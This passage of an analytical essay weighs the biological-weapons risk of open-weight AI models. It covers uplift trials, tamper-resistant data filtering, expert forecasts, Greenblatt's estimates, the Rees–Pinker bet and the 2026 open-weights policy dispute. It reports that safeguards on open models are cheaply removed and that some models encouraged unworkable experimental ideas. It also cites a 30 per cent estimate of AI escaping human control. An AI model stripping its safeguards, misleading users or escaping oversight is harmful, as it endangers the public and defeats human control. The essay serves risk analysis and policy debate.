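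The nearest substitute is a set of written exercises that Anthropic gave to biologists with doctorates. Using its Mythos and Opus models, the biologists worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than people who had only the internet, but every plan contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas, according to the same Hindustan Times article.

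These results raise the possibility that experts gain more than novices. An expert can ask precise questions, recognise errors and do the work by hand. There are far fewer experts than novices, but each starts with a much higher chance of success. If a model raised one expert's chance from 10 to 20 per cent, it would add as much risk as raising the chances of a thousand novices from zero to 0.01 per cent each. Trials that test only novices could miss most of the added risk.

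### Open models with their safeguards removed

The laboratory trial used closed models that open models have probably since overtaken. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and judged it to be only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

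Researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion when they tested several open-weight models in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads this work, says the models' capabilities are "quite comparable to those of frontier models" and that removing their safeguards is trivial and cheap.

Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. A person would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she adds that AI is advancing very fast in biology but has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds.

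Her position is consistent, because a model's answers can be close to the best available while an attack remains very difficult. The RAND results therefore support a higher estimate of the knowledge in open models, but they don't show how much those models raise p. Guerra acknowledges that testing the whole process is extremely hard. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, and an experiment that stops earlier doesn't measure all of p.

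There is even less evidence about individual open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to testing that account for the particular risks of open weights. Of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

Measuring uplift against internet access alone also overstates the marginal risk of an open release if closed models give much of the same help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication that safeguards had hindered them.

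### Removing knowledge before release

Developers who filter dangerous material out of a model's training data lower p for every holder, including those who download an altered copy.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether such filtering survives deliberate tampering. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

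This is much better protection than refusals provide, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or that a search tool found. A misuser who had the right documents could therefore ask a filtered model to explain them. The models were also small. Kimi K2 has about 145 times as many weights, and a larger model might be able to use the ordinary biology that remained to infer some of what the filter removed. The experiment measured the models' knowledge, so it doesn't show how much filtering would reduce a novice's success in a laboratory.

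David Manheim proposes in Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data altogether. This broader filter would leave less material from which to reconstruct dangerous knowledge. It would also make the model less useful to people developing vaccines, although they could use a closed model with controlled access.

If ten developers publish equally capable models and nine of them filter their training data, a misuser can download the tenth. Filtering therefore lowers p substantially only if the developers of all the best open models do it, and it can't remove knowledge from models that people already have.

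### From uplift to the probability of a catastrophe

To see what the laboratory result might mean for overall risk, suppose that successful catastrophic attacks would occur at an expected rate of 0.01 a year without AI (an invented baseline) and that AI multiplies this rate by m. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.1m).

| Multiplier (m) | Ten-year probability | Change from the baseline |
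|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 9.5% | None |
| 0.74 (lower end of the interval) | 7% | −2 percentage points |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 13% | +4 percentage points |
| 2.62 (upper end of the interval) | 23% | +14 percentage points |

The same experiment is thus compatible with both a slight fall in the risk and more than a doubling of it. A model could lower the risk by confidently giving bad advice that wastes an attacker's time.

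This calculation is only illustrative, because the trial measured success at a single task and an attack requires many. If success at each of three tasks became 1.42 times as likely and nothing else changed, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high. But the trial's analysis estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the three core tasks together. An attack would also involve stages that the trial left out, where AI might help more, less or not at all.

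How much a model can multiply the success rate also depends on how often people succeed without it. In the trial, more than half of the people without AI grew cells, so even a perfect assistant could not have doubled that rate. If only one person in a million succeeds at a task without AI, a model could in principle multiply the chance by thousands. The modest multiplier from the trial is therefore not an upper limit for harder tasks.

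Forecasters expect the effect on real outbreaks to be smaller than the effect in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold laboratory uplift with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the same proportional relationship held for smaller effects, a laboratory multiplier of 1.42 would raise the rate of outbreaks by about 16 per cent, and one of 2.62 would raise it by about half. With the invented baseline, the ten-year probabilities would then be 11 and 14 per cent, compared with 13 and 23 per cent without this discount. The discount is a judgement, since nobody has observed how laboratory uplift translates into attacks.

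## Published risk estimates and what their authors conclude

Several people have used evidence like the laboratory trial to estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe. Most of their estimates lie between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent. The estimates agree less than this range suggests, because some are for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and others are for a pandemic that kills tens of millions.

### Greenblatt's estimate for open models

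In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an estimate of the risk from open-weight models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological weapons. He thought that releasing the weights of such models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points and cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average.

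The two numbers don't quite match. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, and 0.1 per cent of that is 30,000. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.3 per cent a year, an average of 100 million deaths per pandemic, or smaller increases in both, such as 0.2 per cent and 50 million. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme cases could raise the average well above 30 million. He also calls the estimate very uncertain, and a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in its inputs.

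The main input is the number of would-be attackers who are at least slightly competent. START has recorded about 0.8 biological attacks and attempts a year worldwide. If a model left that number unchanged but gave each attempt a one-in-800 chance of starting a pandemic, it would add a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. However, the recent biological attacks in those data all used toxins, which aren't contagious. Greenblatt's figure therefore requires some people to attempt attacks with contagious agents, which terrorists have hardly tried in recent years. He thinks publicity about a few early incidents involving AI could inspire copycat biological attacks, as has happened with mass shootings.

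One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that terrorists don't try to maximise damage. The security writer Bruce Schneier once held a contest for plots that would do a lot of damage for little money, and received many ideas that required no biological weapon. Real terrorists have rarely attempted anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of people who try to maximise damage lowers the risk substantially. But he found it hard to be confident that there are too few of them to make even a few slightly competent attempts, and a few would be enough to support a probability as low as his.

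This reply refutes the claim that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't support 0.1 per cent over 0.01 per cent, because the record of past attacks is compatible with both. It is also unclear when Greenblatt's estimate starts to apply. In 2025 he thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that OpenAI's closed model o3, properly used, already exceeded the capability level he had in mind. Open models have probably overtaken o3, but the trial with novices found that models of that generation gave little help in a laboratory.

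### Surveys of experts and forecasters

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers AI in general. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, on how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent.

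In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute then asked experts how their estimates would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. With safeguards, the 1.25 per cent figure fell to 0.4 per cent. The safeguards included keeping the most advanced models closed, protecting them against users who try to get around their refusals, and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from closing the weights.

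Most of the experts expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied an annual risk of 1.5 per cent.

A second survey suggests that people did not take the earlier estimates literally. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result of the laboratory trial with novices and the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate for the outbreak was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had passed the virology test by then. The respondents and the definition of the event had changed, so the comparison is rough. But people may find a test result more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened and no attack has followed.

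Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a later trial found that a quarter of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without it, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent.

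Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Virologists were also less accurate than superforecasters in predicting how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The median virologist expected 40 per cent and superforecasters expected 16 per cent, but the true figure was 5 per cent. Experts have thus underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

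*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closest to calculating N times p, because it starts from the number of people with the relevant ability. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which would add 12,000 deaths a year on average.

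| Estimate | Event | Annual chance before the change | Annual chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Not stated | Somewhat more than 0.1 points higher if capable models are open |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Forecasting Research Institute, second survey | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% if AI gives novices no large uplift | 0.7% if it gives them a fivefold uplift |
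| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities* | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI enables many more graduates |

Greenblatt's probability is the lowest in the last column, but his expected death toll is more than eight times that of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities*, mainly because his estimate is for a larger event. Dividing that paper's 12,000 deaths by its added chance of 0.85 per cent gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than in a pandemic like COVID-19. Greenblatt's probability is also compatible with the experts' much higher one. They thought AI that matched top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. If one in twelve of those extra epidemics grew as large as COVID-19, the annual risk of a pandemic on that scale would rise by 0.1 points.

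Only Greenblatt's estimate isolates the effect of open weights. The second survey's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which are not misuse. The other figures concern what AI can do, regardless of how people get access to it.

At 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one event in a decade is 3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent a year it is 14 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives much higher figures, but for a much smaller event. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. At a constant rate, these are about 4 and 5 per cent a year. A failed control system or a cyberattack could qualify, so these estimates are of little use for judging the risk of a pandemic.

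### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet on a similar question. Rees wagered on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, quotes a further condition that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

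Rees relied on the argument from large numbers. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. The science writer Matt Ridley says Rees was thinking of "individual weirdos" as well as organised terrorists. Pinker replied by splitting p into stages. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

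Then COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men recount that most scientists favoured an animal origin when the bet fell due in January 2021, which would have made Pinker the winner. But they agreed to wait because they could not dismiss a laboratory leak.

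In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that they took this rule from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) has the same criterion, and the site resolved it as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

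Shortly before the deadline, however, Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted that way. Both therefore thought the event Rees had predicted had probably happened, even though they expected him to lose. Ridley points out that most of the agencies had never taken a position on the origin, so their silence was hardly evidence. But 23 former members of a World Health Organization advisory group, who studied the question for longer, conclude in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they are not certain.

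Even an undisputed result would have been weak evidence about a small annual probability. The bet covered about 18 years from the time Rees proposed it. The chance of no such event in 18 years would be 95 per cent if the annual chance were 0.3 per cent, and 76 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should, after 18 years without an event, give the lower one a probability of 55 per cent.

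Rees's even bet would have been fair only if the annual risk was almost 4 per cent, which gives a 50 per cent chance over 18 years. That rate is well above all the estimates in the table, so Pinker could easily have been right to take the bet even if the highest of them is correct. A proven leak from Wuhan would not have been a measure of the danger from misusers, because it would have been an accident in a professional laboratory.

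### Weighing deaths against other AI risks

Greenblatt values the deaths he expects from open models at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, using $1 million to $10 million per life. To justify that cost in ordinary economic terms, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent to world output, which he doubts they would. On these grounds alone, he would consider the releases harmful, but he doesn't conclude that people should campaign against open models.

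Open models let researchers outside the big companies study how AI systems work, and they show the public what AI can do. Greenblatt expects both effects to make it less likely that future AI systems escape human control, a risk he puts at about 30 per cent. He expects such takeovers and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average.

A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and ten years of deaths at 100,000 a year is one million. Open models would therefore make up for the million deaths by reducing the larger risk by just one part in 1,600. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.2 per cent of humanity, the necessary reduction would be one part in 16, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends more on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is, and on whether open models make it less likely at all, than on the estimate for biological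 attacks. He acknowledges that open models might also increase the danger by helping more developers build powerful systems.

Another reader doubted that the largest open models help safety research much, because researchers mostly use small ones. If so, developers could release small models and keep the largest closed with little harm to research. Removing virology from a small model's training data would also upset fewer customers than removing it from a large model's. This seems a better compromise than releasing everything, though it would work only until small models became dangerous too.

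Greenblatt calls such releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he doesn't advocate them. He thinks a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and he would prefer that an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, decide. He would also oppose open weights for more capable models, including any that could greatly speed up AI research or the design of new biological weapons.

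### Surveillance and its critics

Bostrom draws a more radical conclusion from his thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons. He argues that a civilisation that wanted general protection against such technologies would need a far greater capacity to stop crimes before they happen and, for some technologies, also effective global governance. He thinks such prevention would require real-time surveillance of everyone, perhaps before the technology was invented. In terms of the formula, his approach would leave N unchanged and aim to stop every attempt.

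He says these considerations don't settle whether such surveillance would be desirable. He also lists narrower measures for biology, including background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would protect against fewer dangers but don't require watching the whole population.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has shown that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his response to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and didn't find one. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the trend has already begun, and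 Binder's count of chemical and biological attacks, which has generally declined since about 2000, supports it. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who is concerned about a future invention, because data on past attacks would not have predicted it if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

Hanson also worries about designing institutions around extreme cases. In his paper, Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger policing and world government because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. Unlikely disasters that only a powerful government could prevent are hard to weigh against unlikely ones that only such a government could cause. He would rather improve how governments do their current work before giving them more to do.

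### The open letter and Amodei's answer

The dispute became a political issue in the United States in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

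Dozens of organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* puts the number of signatories at 77. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that closed models are not safe by default, because outsiders may be unable to detect misuse or failures in them, and because each model becomes a single point of failure if everyone depends on a few of them.

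The signatories don't estimate how likely misuse is, so their letter can't show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, has the opposite interest.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also argued that the ban under discussion, which would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese models, was impractical because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would remove many holders from N, but their p is close to zero, so the expected number of attacks would hardly change.

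Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory testing for biological, cyber and other dangers before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. They disagree about what to assume in the meantime, especially whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

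Testing would replace some guesswork with evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much capability is too much for an open release, and that decision requires an estimate like those in the table. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, which means persuading China to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

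### When only a few have access

Restricting access to a model reduces the number of holders but gives each remaining holder more power over everyone else. They might misuse that power too, so the same formula applies to them, with p replaced by q, the annual probability that one of them causes a catastrophe. In this invented example, restricting access lowers the risk in one case and raises it in another.

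| | Open weights | Five companies | One government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in control | 10 million | 5 | 1 |
| Annual chance that each causes a catastrophe | One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 50 |
| Chance of at least one a year | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |

A controller's q can reasonably be a million times higher than an ordinary holder's p. Most holders who want to do serious harm can't, but a government that controls the best models already has money, experts and police. An organisation with good intentions could also lose control to a thief, an employee or a new leader. A controller with fewer rivals is harder to stop.

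Customers of closed models can also misuse them. Suppose the five companies serve ten million people who, without monitoring, would cause a catastrophe in 1 per cent of years, and monitoring prevents nine in ten of those catastrophes. The customers would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, for a total of 0.6 per cent. This is still lower than the risk from the open release in the example, but the advantage would disappear if each company's q were twice as high.

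The five companies may not be independent either. If they are all in one country, its government could take control of them all, and the others would then offer no protection against one that went wrong. The possible catastrophes also differ. Someone misusing an open model might start a pandemic, while a government with exclusive access might set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Comparing the probabilities is enough only if the two outcomes are about equally bad.

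Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI to gain military superiority or repress their own people. Misuse by individuals is his second concern. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to the first danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. To address that danger, he proposes restricting sales of advanced chips to China instead of closing open models.

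Some precautions reduce the danger from individuals without giving anyone exclusive control of AI. Greenblatt wants developers of capable open models to leave virology out of the training data and to campaign for better screening of DNA orders.
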